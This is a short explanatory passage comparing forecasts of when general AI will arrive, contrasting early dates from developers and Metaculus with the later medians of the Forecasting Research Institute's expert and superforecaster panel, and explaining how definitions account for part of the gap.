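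Developers and specialist forecasters mostly expect early dates. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that, if the trend holds, in 2027 systems could do tasks that take a person weeks. In July 2026, the median date on the forecasting site Metaculus for the first general AI system was October 2032. Astral Codex Ten puts the current range of opinion at the late 2020s to the 2040s.

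The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports much later dates. Its expert panel gave artificial general intelligence an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. If it does, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Part of the gap comes from the definition, since the panel's version had to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, while Metaculus asks about a system that passes a fixed set of tests. The institute also found, in a separate 2026 report on the future of AI research, that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. An expert can accept that finding and still expect a late date, because a system may pass every benchmark yet be unable to do some part of nearly every job.
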